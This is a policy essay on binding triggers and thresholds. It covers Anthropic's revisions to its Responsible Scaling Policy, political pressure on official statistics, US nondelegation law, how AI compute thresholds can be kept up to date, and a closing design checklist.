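### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tested whether a company could bind itself without a law. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) specified that if stricter safeguards weren't ready, the company would use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that, it would withdraw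 the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its standards if a competitor crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this exception had broadened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe.

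Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the general promise to pause.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal or deletion; training pauses | No general duty to pause |
| Effect of competitors | Anthropic may lower its standards if a competitor is careless | For the most capable models, Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
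| AI research threshold | Doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher; a second, higher threshold | Compressing two years of AI progress into one |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at the higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting an outside trust | The same |

The new conditions for delay leave out the most dangerous case, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors aren't all safe, so the policy requires no delay.

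Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company pauses and the others don't, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Whether this justifies continuing depends on how much influence the company has. Suppose five developers each add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses, its 2 points are removed, and the total falls unless its absence adds an average of at least half a point to the risk from each of the other four.

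Anthropic (2026) adds that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It also reports that the old policy worked in one important respect, by pushing the company to develop better filters to block help with biological weapons. This is some evidence for Kydland and Prescott's view that people prepare when they expect a rule to apply.

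Williams and Freund report another reason for the change. Crossing a threshold could require a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. On February 10, according to its version log, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level researcher threshold but said this was getting harder to establish with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. The timing is a good reason not to let a company change a threshold that binds it. It doesn't prove that Anthropic made the change to avoid crossing the threshold, and the company did publish a report on the model's sabotage risk.

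The critics complain mainly about trust. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast like Ulysses. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

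Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They prefer an honest change to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they note that existing safeguards stayed in place. They also welcome the new reports on overall risk, due every three to six months, although Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. Their defense is reasonable, but in making it they concede that nobody could have relied on the old promise. They worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without offering anything in return.

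Nine months later Anthropic chose to delay a model anyway. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the model's release. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training, as does Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, which suggests that investors don't always punish a short pause. (They were also reacting to other announcements made that day.)

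A voluntary delay can prevent harm just as well as a compulsory one, but outsiders can't plan around it because the company decides when it starts and ends. Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh notes that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap roughly indicates how much longer a delay a company will accept if its competitors face the same rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing these steps, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" but asks for legislation to slow development.

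Anthropic has continued to revise its policy. Version 3.2 let the outside trust request independent reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers, a useful step toward outside certification. The current version is 3.4, from July (Anthropic, 2026), the ninth in less than three years.

### Pressure on the numbers

A trigger also gives people a reason to interfere with its indicator. On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. The same day, President Trump called the figures rigged, without giving evidence, and dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, despite the post's four-year term.

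Career statisticians compile the figures, so replacing the commissioner would not easily change them. But any successor knows they can be fired over an unwelcome number. If the same number could start a trillion dollars of payments, a president would have even more reason to apply pressure.

Figures can also go missing. The bureau could not run its household survey in October 2025 because of the government shutdown, so that month has no official unemployment rate. It did call staff back to publish the September price index, because Social Security needed it to calculate the next pension increase. A program with millions of recipients can help protect the statistic it depends on.

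A government can also change whether a trigger is met by changing how the statistic is calculated. Argentina had issued securities that paid investors extra if economic growth passed a threshold, which was about 3.2 percent for 2013. Growth that year first appeared to be about 4.9 percent. The government then adopted a new base year for its accounts, which lowered the figure to about 3 percent, and it paid nothing. In 2023, the High Court in London ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. People waiting for a basic income would not have the contract or the foreign court that the investors relied on. A statute should therefore require the government to calculate the statistic with both the old and new methods when it makes a change, and to adjust the threshold by the difference.

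Lobbyists may find it easier to change a definition than to repeal a law. In 2013, President Obama proposed linking pensions to a price index that rises about a quarter of a percentage point more slowly each year than the existing one, which would have left benefits about 5 percent lower after twenty years. Retirees' groups noticed, and the White House left the idea out of its next budget. A change to the definition of the capital share would attract less attention and could have a much larger effect. In the earlier example, counting some self-employed income as pay and subtracting depreciation lowered capital's share from 50 to 35 percent. With a threshold of 42 percent, that would eliminate a payment of $3,790 per adult.

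### What an American agency may decide

American courts have long accepted laws that depend on a later finding. The Tariff Act of 1890 told the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and some other goods from countries that charged unreasonable duties on American products. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court rejected importers' argument that Congress had given away its power to make law, because Congress had already decided what would happen and the president only had to determine whether the condition held.

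*J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928) allowed more discretion. A 1922 law let the president raise or lower tariffs by up to half to offset differences between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge used it to raise the duty on barium dioxide from 4 to 6 cents a pound. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow. It last struck down a federal law for lacking such a principle in the 1930s, and it upheld another broad delegation in 2025.

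A basic income formula easily passes this test, since the agency only does arithmetic. A law that names a capability and lets an agency choose how to measure it would probably pass too. A law is more likely to fail if it lets an official take any action against any model that seems dangerous.

Congress has less freedom in choosing who certifies the result. A 1985 law on automatic budget cuts gave the final calculation to the Comptroller General, an official whom Congress can remove. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that such an official can't carry out the law. The certifying body therefore has to be in the executive branch, where the president may be able to dismiss its head, so the law should leave that person little to decide. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. If Congress wants experts to define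 a capability test, the law should explicitly give them that power.

### Keeping a line up to date

A threshold can become ineffective even if nobody interferes with it. Suppose the computing power needed for a given AI ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could then have an equally capable successor in 2029 that takes only 1.25 × 10^25. The successor would be just as dangerous but exempt from the state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

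In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments written for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They point out that the final draft of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had no way to update its definitions except to adjust for inflation. A compute threshold goes out of date when developers train a small model to imitate a large one, or give a model more computing power when it answers.

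They expect three objections to updating: companies couldn't plan, agencies might extend their own powers, and a state agency might lack the expertise. In response, they propose regular reviews with fixed procedures, a competent agency with enough money and data, and a clause that limits what the agency can change. For example, the clause could let updates cover only the most advanced models in some field or models that substantially increase a named risk.

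That would stop an agency from stretching a law about catastrophes to cover ordinary chatbots, but it would do much less to stop a pressured agency from raising the threshold until the law covers no models. The law therefore also needs a minimum scope, such as always covering the most capable model from each leading developer.

Existing laws give the power to update triggers to different bodies. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. This makes it harder for an agency to weaken the law quietly, but the legislature may ignore the recommendations. In the European Union, the Commission can change the compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The European method is better suited to a technology that changes within months, provided the law limits how far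 the Commission can move the threshold.

An update should also apply only to models whose training has not begun. Otherwise a company with a nearly finished model could lobby to move the threshold just above it.

Income programs drift too. In 1984, the United States began taxing Social Security benefits for single people with incomes above $25,000 and couples above $32,000. Congress has never adjusted these thresholds for inflation, and the share of recipients who owe the tax has risen from under a tenth to about half. A dollar amount in a basic income law, such as a $50 monthly floor, would also lose value unless the law indexed it to inflation.

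### A short design list

- An executive agency should certify the result by a fixed date. It should have no financial stake in the outcome, and a court should be able to order it to act if it misses the deadline.
- The statute should contain the full formula, including the data series, the base year and the treatment of revisions, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. For a capability line, the agency should publish the passing score before testing begins, though it may need to keep dangerous questions secret.
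- A backup indicator should take over if the main one is late or discontinued. Tax records could replace the national accounts for a payment, and a second laboratory could replace the first for a capability test.
- The law should set dates for reviewing the indicator and the threshold, perhaps every two years for a payment and every six months for a capability line.
- The policy should start without a vote, and stopping it early should require one. In the United States this means a new law, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Such a high barrier would also prolong a false alarm, so the formula should reduce payments by itself when the capital share falls, and a developer should be able to get a restriction lifted by showing that its model is below the line.
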